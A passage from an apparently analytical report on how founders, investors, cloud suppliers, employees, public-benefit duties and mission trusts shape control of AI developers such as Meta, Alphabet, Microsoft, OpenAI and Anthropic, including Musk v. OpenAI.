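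Several of them sued a week later. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) describes their complaint, which gives one side's account of the negotiations. In August Zuckerberg asked for 20 Class C shares for each existing share, plus a pay package. The committee called this excessive and offered a dividend that would just cover the tax and be paid only if the tax passed. According to the complaint, he then "bullied" the committee by threatening to move out of California and to block any issue of new voting shares to fund Meta's plans. The final terms would let him sell about $23.8 billion of stock at once.

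The plaintiffs call the first threat empty because the tax would apply to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026. The second threat shows how a controller can bargain with votes without casting them. If the complaint is right, the directors had to choose between giving Zuckerberg what he wanted and putting the company's fundraising at risk.

The case may depend largely on whether the committee's three members (Kimmitt, the investor Charlie Songhurst and Tony Xu, head of the delivery company DoorDash) were independent. Since 2025, Delaware law has protected many deals with a controlling shareholder if a disinterested committee approved them in good faith, even without a vote of the other shareholders. The complaint says that Xu gave at least two million dollars to a campaign against the tax. Meta says the committee was independent and has promised to defend the plan.

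The lawsuits have already delayed the plan. Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* reports that the Delaware court refused Meta's request for a full trial before the new charter takes effect on 19 January 2027. Meta then agreed not to issue Class C shares while the cases continue, and a trial is due in April (Dobler (2026), *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*). The ten suits are now consolidated into one (Scott (2026), *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power*). The same court has blocked a plan to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, though Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* notes that it allowed Cloudflare to seek an immediate appeal.

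Zuckerberg has given up a similar plan once before. In 2016 Facebook, now Meta, proposed issuing non-voting shares so that he could give away stock and keep control. He had enough votes to approve the plan alone, but shareholders sued. They produced text messages in which Marc Andreessen, a director on the committee negotiating with Zuckerberg, advised Zuckerberg during the talks. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. So far, courts have done more than shareholder votes to limit his control, but they can act only when he changes the terms of that control, and would not stop him from building a data centre or training a model.

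### Alphabet's three classes of shares

Google settled a dispute over the same device more than a decade ago. Alphabet now has three classes of shares.

| Class | Votes per share | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| A | One | The public |
| B | Ten | Mainly Page and Brin; not listed |
| C | None | The public, employees and the founders |

Google distributed the first Class C shares in 2014, one for each existing share, so it could keep issuing stock without reducing the founders' share of the votes. Shareholders had sued to stop the distribution and settled just before trial. Google agreed to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded well below Class A during the first year, and it paid out about 520 million dollars. The price gap reflected how much investors valued a vote, even though their votes could not change the outcome.

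At the end of 2024, Page and Brin held nearly nine-tenths of Class B shares and about 52 per cent of all votes. Their Class B shares were only about 6 per cent of Alphabet's equity, though they also own Class C shares, which they can sell or give away without losing votes. Page has slightly more than a quarter of the votes and Brin slightly less. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, each would need the support of other shareholders.

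Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in December 2019, when Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, also became chief executive of Alphabet, but they remain directors. By Means's test they jointly control the company, because together they can choose the whole board. Zuckerberg has the same power at Meta and also runs the company as chief executive. There is no publicly known case since 2019 of Page and Brin using their votes to replace a director or overrule Pichai, though they do use them to defeat proposals for equal voting.

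The founders' influence is harder to observe than their votes. The New York Times reported that Pichai brought both founders into meetings about AI strategy after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Brin returned to working with the engineers on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and in early 2025 he urged them in a memo to spend about 60 hours a week on it. He had no executive title that gave him the authority to order this. But managers are likely to listen to someone who can help replace the board, and Pichai may avoid decisions he expects the founders to oppose. Decisions avoided in this way would leave no record, so a lack of open conflict is weak evidence that the founders' votes do not matter.

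If Page and Brin lost confidence in Pichai, they could remove him, as OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, without needing anyone else's votes. Like that board, they would have to find a successor the staff would work for. If they died or sold their Class B shares, Alphabet could move towards management control without any change in its executives or products.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

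Founders who sell their company keep only the powers the buyer grants them. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for a reported 400 million pounds. They insisted on an ethics board, and The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that the two sides had signed an agreement giving that board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Google never disclosed who sat on the board.

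DeepMind's founders began seeking more autonomy around 2015, when Google reorganised under Alphabet and made several of its projects separate companies. DeepMind's leaders believed that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, they described a plan to separate from Google. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest early account of the talks with Google in May 2021.

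One proposal was to make DeepMind a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that has no shareholders and is common among charities. Alphabet would have continued to fund DeepMind and received an exclusive licence to its technology, but would have promised not to use that technology for weapons or surveillance. Because DeepMind would have had no shareholders, nobody could have controlled it through Means's usual routes, although Alphabet's funding would still have given Alphabet influence. DeepMind registered new companies in 2019 to prepare for the separation, and lawyers for both sides discussed details such as whether the two would keep sharing computer code.

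In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks had ended without an agreement. Google has not fully explained why, but DeepMind was in a weak bargaining position. It lost 477 million pounds in 2019, earned nearly all its revenue from other Alphabet companies and relied on Google's computers. Alphabet had also written off a loan of about 1.1 billion pounds to DeepMind. AI was becoming central to Google's products, and a licence with ethical limits was worth less to Google than the full ownership it already had. The founders could threaten to leave, but they no longer had any DeepMind shares to vote.

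OpenAI and Anthropic each gave power to a body charged with protecting the company's mission while the founders could still decide who got votes. DeepMind's founders tried to take power back from Google, which already owned the company and had no need to give it up. Google instead told staff that an ethics body made up mostly of its own senior executives would review DeepMind's work.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis runs it and reports to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board and so ultimately to Page and Brin. Hassabis has more people and computing power than he had at DeepMind, and probably more influence over Google's products, but his superiors can overrule or dismiss him. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, uses DeepMind had wanted to rule out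 by contract. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, so he may have changed his mind about the limits as well as lost the power to impose them.

### Microsoft and management control

Microsoft has one class of common stock, so its co-founder Bill Gates had no special votes and lost voting power whenever he sold or gave away shares. In the 1990s his stake was still large enough for La Porta and colleagues to class the company as family-owned, but he left the board in 2020 and now owns about 1 per cent. In 2025 the largest shareholder was the fund manager Vanguard, which held about 9 per cent on behalf of millions of savers. Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive, owns far less than 0.1 per cent.

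Among the large companies that develop AI, Microsoft comes closest to Berle and Means's management control. No shareholder, including its chief executive, Satya Nadella, can outvote the rest, and the board normally nominates the only candidates for its seats. Ownership is still much more concentrated than at the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1929. A few large fund managers can now discuss a problem with the board and vote against directors if they are not satisfied.

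In 2013, when Microsoft was struggling in mobile phones, ValueAct, an investment firm with less than 1 per cent of its shares, pressed its managers for change. That August Steve Ballmer announced that he would retire as chief executive, and a week later Microsoft offered ValueAct a board seat. Ballmer may have been ready to leave anyway. But ValueAct's threat to nominate its own directors was credible because other shareholders might have supported them, whereas at Meta such support would have no effect.

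Scattered ownership has not made Microsoft noticeably more cautious about AI. It spent more than 80 billion dollars on capital projects in the year to June 2025, more than Meta spent in 2025. On the January day in 2026 when Meta's shares rose 10 per cent, Microsoft's fell by about as much, partly because investors worried about its AI spending. Microsoft too kept building. Founder control therefore cannot be the main reason for the size of the industry's investment. Founder control matters more if the investment fails, because Microsoft's shareholders could replace the board that approved it, while Meta's would need Zuckerberg's consent.

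## What investors, suppliers and employees can do without votes

People without votes can still influence a company if it needs something from them. Frontier AI developers need billions of dollars before a new model earns anything, computing capacity that only a few companies can supply, a way to reach business customers, and researchers who can easily find other work.

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two responses to an organisation that performs badly. People can try to change it from within (voice) or leave (exit). In a company, voice includes votes, board seats and contractual rights to refuse consent. Exit includes withholding money, selling shares, cutting off supplies and resigning.

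Selling shares is usually the weakest kind of exit, because another investor buys them and the company keeps the money it originally raised. A lower share price hurts the company mainly when it wants to sell new shares or pays its staff in them. An investor who refuses to pay the next instalment does more damage, because the company has probably planned to spend that money. A threat to leave is also credible only if whoever makes it could bear the loss. A cloud provider can credibly threaten to withdraw chips if another developer would rent them the next day, but not if they would stand idle.

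### Investors that are also suppliers

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is an FTC staff report on what they supplied up to September 2024. It describes "circular spending", in which a cloud company invests in a developer that promises to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. One cloud company wrote internally that it risked little, because it could rent the capacity to someone else or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

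The partnerships also gave the cloud companies some influence without votes. At least one received advance notice of important decisions, and at least one could consult with or advise the developer's leaders. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model through its own service before putting it on the partner's cloud. Some cloud companies also saw confidential revenue and customer figures that few ordinary shareholders in a private company would see. The FTC staff withheld most of the names, so outsiders cannot match each term to a company.

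The staff did not judge whether any of this broke the law. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Troutman, called the report's significance uncertain after the change of administration in Washington.

### The main partnerships in late 2026

Microsoft has lost some of its influence over OpenAI since the FTC collected its evidence. It gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, it lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The companies amended their agreement again in April 2026, making Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs until 2032, non-exclusive and allowing OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud provider.

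Microsoft has also come to depend on OpenAI, which brought it $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70 per cent. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. That may still be largely true, but Microsoft would now lose about 11 per cent of its own revenue by doing so.

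Amazon and Google own non-voting Class N stock in Anthropic, and both have agreed to pay in stages. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google committed $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Rijo reports that Google can tie this $30 billion to revenue targets. Amazon offered up to $20 billion on top of the $5 billion it invested that spring. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that Amazon also provides a credit facility, which becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing. Anthropic can therefore borrow from Amazon at about the time it has to start paying for that capacity.

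| | Microsoft in OpenAI | SoftBank in OpenAI | Amazon in Anthropic | Google in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | About 27% in October 2025 | About 11% at the end of 2025; about 13% expected after further instalments | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Votes | Ordinary shares, which cannot appoint directors | Ordinary shares, which cannot appoint directors | None, except where the law requires them | None, except where the law requires them |
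| Board | No seat or observer | No seat | No seat | No seat |
| Consent | Had to agree to the 2025 restructuring | No publicly known veto | Only a class vote required by law | Only a class vote required by law |
| Exclusivity | Ended in April 2026 | None | None | None |
| Conditions on money | OpenAI must buy $250 billion of cloud services | Half of the 2025 investment depended on restructuring | Credit depends on Amazon delivering capacity | $30 billion depends on milestones |

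The 27 per cent figure for Microsoft's stake may be out of date, because the March 2026 fundraising diluted earlier shareholders. IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, still gave that figure in July.

Anthropic's contracts also limit how much of the company its suppliers can own. Amazon has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all into shares, but it can convert them only while its stake is 12 per cent or less (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). (The limit evidently uses a broader count of shares than the 14.6 per cent figure does.) Nolan puts Google's limit at 15 per cent. If Google's share purchase at the listing had exceeded its limit, Google would have put the rest of the money into a note (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*,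 2026). The limits therefore restrict the suppliers' shareholdings much more than how much they can invest.

### SoftBank's deadline

OpenAI's restructuring shows how an investor can put pressure on a company by making money conditional. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not become a for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, in two payments. The size of the second depended on whether OpenAI restructured by 31 December 2025:

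With the restructuring: $10 billion + $30 billion = $40 billion

Without it: $10 billion + $10 billion = $20 billion

Keeping the old structure would have cost OpenAI $20 billion when it was losing money and had promised to spend far more on data centres. Investors could not remove the nonprofit board, so no shareholder vote could have put it under that much pressure.

SoftBank's deadline also helped Microsoft. The restructuring replaced Microsoft's old claim on profits with ordinary shares, so OpenAI needed its agreement, and the two companies negotiated for months. The delay brought OpenAI closer to losing half the investment, which gave it a reason to accept terms it might otherwise have resisted. Microsoft received its 27 per cent stake, a long licence and the $250 billion cloud contract.

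OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, nine weeks before the deadline, and SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its own commitment in December. But the investors did not get everything in OpenAI's original plan, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted in May that the nonprofit keep control. SoftBank did not withdraw, because it had won ordinary shares without a cap on profits, which mattered more to its returns than who appointed the directors. The two states could have gone to court to stop the transaction, so they had more influence than SoftBank did with its $20 billion.

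It is harder to tell how far SoftBank pushed OpenAI's leaders against their wishes. OpenAI had announced its first restructuring plan in December 2024, three months before the agreement with SoftBank. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that OpenAI justified the change by saying that donations and capped profits could not pay for AGI. A chief executive who already wants a change may welcome an investor's deadline, because it makes the alternative look unaffordable to reluctant directors. SoftBank's condition probably affected the timing of the restructuring more than the decision to attempt it.

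### Anthropic's compute commitments

Anthropic's largest obligations are to the companies that provide its computing power. By early November 2026 it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The payments extend over about two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ($17.0 billion × 4 = $68 billion). That revenue had grown by 47 per cent in a single quarter, and if growth continues, the commitments will soon be small relative to revenue, but they could ruin the company if growth stalls. Mitchell Green of Lead Edge Capital, an investor, said before the listing that Anthropic would have to grow substantially to meet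 them, according to EconoTimes.

Much of this money will go to Anthropic's shareholders. The table compares what three of them had invested with the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with each. Microsoft's figures come from its November 2025 agreement and leave out the shares it bought at the listing.

| Shareholder | Money invested | Anthropic's promised spending | Spending per dollar invested |
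|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | At least $110 billion | $6.1 |
| Google | About $33 billion | At least $121.3 billion | $3.7 |
| Microsoft | $5 billion | $30 billion | $6.0 |

Under the arrangements FTC staff described, Anthropic had promised to spend roughly one dollar for each dollar invested, so the investors' money could pay for most of the cloud services they sold to Anthropic. Anthropic must now get most of the money for those services from other sources, mainly its customers.

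Anthropic owes minimum payments to Amazon and Google whether or not it uses the capacity. These payments average about $6.9 billion a quarter, or 41 per cent of third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic's directors delayed a new model for three months because of a safety concern, the older models would continue to earn money, but the company would still owe about $6.9 billion and would have less revenue to pay it with. The contracts would make the delay more expensive even if neither supplier objected to it.

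Anthropic could keep more freedom by renting computers for short periods, but this is expensive. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under long contracts. Mainly because of this expense and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. It can also finance chips from the chip designer Broadcom with $42 billion of notes, according to Rijo's article on the October exhibits. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, and at that rate a debt grows by more than half in five years.

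A supplier that owns shares also has different interests from other shareholders. Suppose Anthropic buys an extra $1 billion of capacity from Amazon, Amazon keeps a hypothetical 30 per cent of that as profit, and the capacity turns out to be useless. Amazon earns $300 million on the sale and loses $146 million through its 14.6 per cent stake, so it gains $154 million. Another investor with the same stake would lose $146 million. Amazon cannot use votes to impose such a purchase, but Anthropic should be cautious about Amazon's advice on how much capacity to buy.

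The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The three companies bill the customers, deduct a fee and pass on the rest. They also sell their own AI models. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that cloud companies might put their own computing needs, or those of competitors in which they have invested, ahead of Anthropic's.

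But no single supplier can dictate to Anthropic. Amazon's and Google's minimums together make up only about a quarter of the $895.4 billion, and each company would lose a great deal by harming Anthropic. At the offer price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. These stakes give both companies strong reasons to keep Anthropic in business and growing, and very little reason to want it to slow down.

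### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives a general theory of why people without votes push AI developers towards profit. It builds on a 2017 paper by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of listed companies to give up social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and make it more profitable, for example by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that their own shares will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells at the higher price. Directors who want to keep their positions therefore let the company pollute before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales suggested defences that take power away from shareholders, such as dual-class stock or a board like a charitable foundation's.

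OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted defences of this kind. But they also gave large stakes in future profits to employees and technology companies that they could not easily replace. The chapter calls these groups superstakeholders. Employees on a fixed salary usually prefer a stable employer, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. Shares reverse that preference, and skilled AI researchers have little fear of unemployment anyway. A supplier that takes part of its payment in shares also becomes more willing to take risks. Unlike ordinary shareholders, superstakeholders can cripple a company by leaving it.

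The chapter's main example is Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023, after most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft. The staff had a lot to lose, since OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion at one sale of employees' shares to $80 billion at the next, in February 2024. The chapter describes its account of their motives as speculative, and loyalty to Altman may explain why many of them made the threat.

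SoftBank's deadline suggests that the theory underestimates shareholders who have not yet paid in full. The chapter treats traditional shareholders as almost no threat to these companies' missions, compared with staff and suppliers. SoftBank supplied neither OpenAI's researchers nor its computing power, but it had leverage because it still owed an instalment and could withhold $20 billion that few other investors could have replaced quickly. An investor loses this leverage once it has paid.

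Growing compute commitments also complicate the theory. According to the chapter, suppliers who are only owed money prefer safer strategies because they gain nothing from an enormous success. Google now has both a shareholder's and a creditor's interest in Anthropic, through shares worth $147 billion and a contract worth at least $121.3 billion. The contract gives Google a reason to oppose anything that might bankrupt Anthropic, including a disaster that led a government to shut the company down. But a long delay to a profitable model could also threaten the payments, so a cautious creditor would not necessarily support slower development.

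The chapter considers giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. It points out that someone would have to measure safety, that a board that had drifted from its mission could set easy goals, and that shares released after three years would not reflect harm that appears later. It also considers bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals. These would let a developer pay suppliers in cash instead of shares, but few investors would buy such bonds on the scale AI requires.

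### When employees pressed for restraint

Some employees with valuable shares have asked their company to give up business, with mixed results. If the superstakeholder argument were a complete explanation, such requests would be rare.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees also owned shares, but losing the contract hardly affected their wealth because it was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. Google feared losing researchers it could not easily replace.

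Later protests at Google achieved less. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 employees over sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel worth about $1.2 billion that it shared with Amazon. The comparison with the 2018 Maven protest is imperfect, because fewer people took part, they used more disruptive methods, and the contract was worth far more. But in 2025 Google also withdrew the pledge about weapons that the Maven protest had helped to obtain.

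At OpenAI, Jan Leike, who helped lead the team working on control of very capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. His departure did not visibly slow OpenAI's releases, and it removed a senior critic from the company. Hirschman warned in 1970 that if the people who care most about quality leave first, those who remain are less likely to complain.

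The same month, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, had refused to sign, although he said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise. The exit papers suggest that a company can use shares to make criticism expensive, though Kokotajlo's refusal suggests that shares do not always decide what staff do.

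Former employees had more effect when they appealed to people with legal power. In April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing the plan to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, and others signed a public appeal to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could block the restructuring. OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan the next month, though it is unclear how much the former employees contributed. Employees themselves could only resign, and OpenAI had many applicants to replace them.

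Employees have thus won restraint mainly where the company had little to lose or where an outside authority could act on what they said. OpenAI's staff got their way within days in 2023, when almost all of them agreed and their demand also protected the value of their shares. A staff campaign to halt a major model would have neither such broad agreement nor the same financial motive unless the danger were obvious to most employees.

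### When investors compete to take part

All these pressures weaken when a company has a choice of backers. In 2026 investors competed for new shares in Meta and Anthropic that gave them almost no say, and Anthropic's shares sold above the advertised range of $70 to $78. In such a market, an investor who asked for a board seat or a slower release schedule would probably lose the investment to someone who asked for neither.

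Investors have more influence when money is scarce, but they have used that influence for financial ends. Their reluctance made OpenAI lower its fundraising target in 2026 and helped push Meta to cut costs in 2022. Investors can restrain leaders by making expensive plans harder to fund. A shortage of money would also slow AI development, but it would not necessarily make AI development safer, since a company short of money may cut safety work or release a product early to bring in revenue.

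Investors' funding conditions also favour growth. Google can tie payments to Anthropic's revenue, and SoftBank tied its payments to OpenAI adopting a structure without capped profits. The same kind of contract could make an instalment depend on an outside safety test, but none of the four partnerships is publicly known to include such a condition. SoftBank's agreement shows that company leaders will accept demanding conditions when they need the money, but large investors rarely have a financial reason to ask for a delay.

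## Whether public-benefit duties and mission bodies restrain leaders

Investors and suppliers seldom ask a frontier AI developer to slow down, and employees who have asked have rarely succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic have two other restraints on their leaders. Directors have a legal duty to weigh the public benefit against profit, and a body responsible for protecting the company's mission (the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust) chooses most or all of the directors. Each restraint works only if someone is able and willing to enforce it.

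### What a court can do about a PBC's directors

Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight a PBC's directors should give each of the three interests they must balance: shareholders' returns, the people the company affects and the stated public benefit. As Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a board may weigh all three equally, or give shareholders' returns 20 per cent and the other two 40 per cent each.

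Suppose directors score a planned model release at +10 for profit, −4 for the people affected and −4 for the public benefit.

Equal weights: (10 − 4 − 4) ÷ 3 ≈ +0.7

Weights of 20, 40 and 40 per cent: (0.2 × 10) − (0.4 × 4) − (0.4 × 4) = −1.2

A board's decision satisfies the public-benefit duty if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". One board could release a model for profit and another could hold it back for safety, and if both decisions met this test, a judge would have no basis for choosing between them. The duty therefore protects a board that gives up safety for profit as well as one that gives up profit for safety.

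Only shareholders with 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company, can sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the spring of 2026, 2 per cent was worth about $19 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, about 24,100 shares are enough at the offer price of $83. Anthropic's trust, which is meant to protect the company's purpose, owns a single share with no claim on profits. That share would hardly meet either threshold, so the trust apparently cannot sue and has to rely on replacing directors. The OpenAI Foundation could both sue and replace directors, because it also owns a large economic stake.

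A shareholder who won a suit over how directors balanced competing interests would rarely receive damages. The statute lets a PBC's charter protect directors from damages for poor balancing unless they had a conflict of interest, and OpenAI's charter does so. A court could still order directors to stop or reconsider an action, but Fried and Reiter note that the lack of damages weakens the financial incentive to sue.

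The people meant to benefit cannot sue to enforce the duty. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. This limit has a practical reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both name humanity as the beneficiary, so without it anyone could challenge any decision, whether they wanted AI developed faster or stopped. But the limit also means that only shareholders can enforce a duty that exists partly to protect other people from shareholders' interests.

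Some scholars cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* consider the PBC almost redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who consider other people's interests. *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a Delaware decision from July 2026, makes that view harder to hold. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, quotes the court as saying that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while PBC directors must balance stockholders' interests with others. An ordinary board can still sacrifice modest amounts of profit by describing the decision as good for business in the long run, but a PBC's board can sacrifice large amounts openly. The law therefore helps directors who already want to put the public first, but does little to make reluctant directors do so.

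### Enforcing a charity's or a trust's purpose

OpenAI's Foundation is a charity, and Anthropic's trust is what lawyers call a purpose trust. Different people can enforce each.

| Legal form | Who can go to court | What would usually move them to sue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company | A loss on their shares | Courts defer to directors, and damages are rare |
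| Delaware charity | The charity's own directors and the attorney general | Harm to the charity's purpose | Officials have little time and many charities to watch |
| Purpose trust | Whoever the trust agreement names; at Anthropic, the company and large, long-standing shareholders | Trustees who harm the company | The enforcers may profit if trustees are lax |

Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who neglects them, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its creator must name an enforcer or a court will appoint one. *Amoral Drift* observes that Anthropic's shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the company, but presumably not trustees who let it follow a profitable and unsafe strategy.

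An attorney general has no shares to protect and is the only enforcer in the table who acts for the public. But the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, whom Fried and Reiter cite, argues that these officials are generally too busy and understaffed to police charities properly. The attorneys general of Delaware and California did stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control in 2025, but the company needed them not to object to a particular transaction. A board that gradually becomes more willing to take risks doesn't need anyone's permission, so officials may never have an occasion to intervene.

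### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the most prominent attempt by a private person to enforce an AI developer's mission. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million. Delaware law does not let donors sue a charity's directors for breach of duty, but Musk argued that his gifts came with conditions that created a charitable trust. He accused OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching that trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. He sought up to $134 billion and the removal of both executives, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

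Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Musk relied on messages from 2015 as evidence. When Altman asked him to donate $30 million over five years, Musk replied that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned to create a pure nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the gifts were too general to create a trust and that OpenAI had spent them years earlier. They also pointed out that the nonprofit now had a stake worth about $200 billion.

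On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The legal limit was three years, and he had filed in August 2024. He said he had not realised what was happening until late 2022, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, but the jury did not accept this. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

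The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, as the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports. They therefore did not decide

- whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust;
- whether OpenAI breached it by moving its staff and technology into a for-profit company;
- whether Microsoft knowingly helped;
- whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival would have barred his claims anyway.

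The court also did not rule on AI safety. The judge repeatedly kept out evidence on the subject and said that a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial".

The outcome shows that a time limit on lawsuits works badly when a mission changes in stages. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, took Microsoft's money in several rounds and removed the caps on profit in 2025. A plaintiff could have shown little harm in 2019, and by the time the harm is obvious it may be too late to sue. But Musk's lawsuit did make OpenAI's leaders answer questions under oath. Without it, the public would know much less about why the board dismissed Altman in 2023, or about the two times the Foundation's safety committee asked for a delay in releasing a model.

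### The criticism that mission bodies do too little

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales attributed amoral drift mainly to the threat of a takeover. They also argued that directors drop social commitments even without a bidder, because they believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. Neither explanation fits OpenAI or Anthropic well. A bidder cannot buy control of a company whose directors the Foundation or the trust elects, and PBC law allows directors to weigh other interests.

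Tallarita was the first to apply the idea to AI companies, in December 2023, just after OpenAI's board had yielded to pressure. He traced that pressure to the companies' need for cash and predicted, in a line Fried and Reiter quote, that even "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". On this view, investors can influence a board without replacing it, because directors know that the company will soon need more funding and decide accordingly.

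In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the conduct of three companies with very similar missions but different legal forms, and concludes that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market". Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation, OpenAI has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation (PBC), and Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust. If legal form strongly affected conduct, the companies would respond differently when money and mission conflicted, and OpenAI's behaviour would have changed with its structure. Lévesque attributes the market pressure mainly to the cost of training and running models. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

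Several decisions at these companies fit her conclusion. Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and OpenAI removed its profit caps when investors made that a condition of funding. Anthropic had a policy of pausing work on a model that might be dangerous. In February 2026, the company said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite.

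Lévesque's claim that the companies resolve any conflict between mission and money in favour of money is too strong. Gadinis recounts that Anthropic told investors it had held back its most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Anthropic also clashed with the US government rather than drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. However, some of this restraint may pay for itself. Gadinis argues that Anthropic's business depends on the trust of banks, insurers and drug makers.

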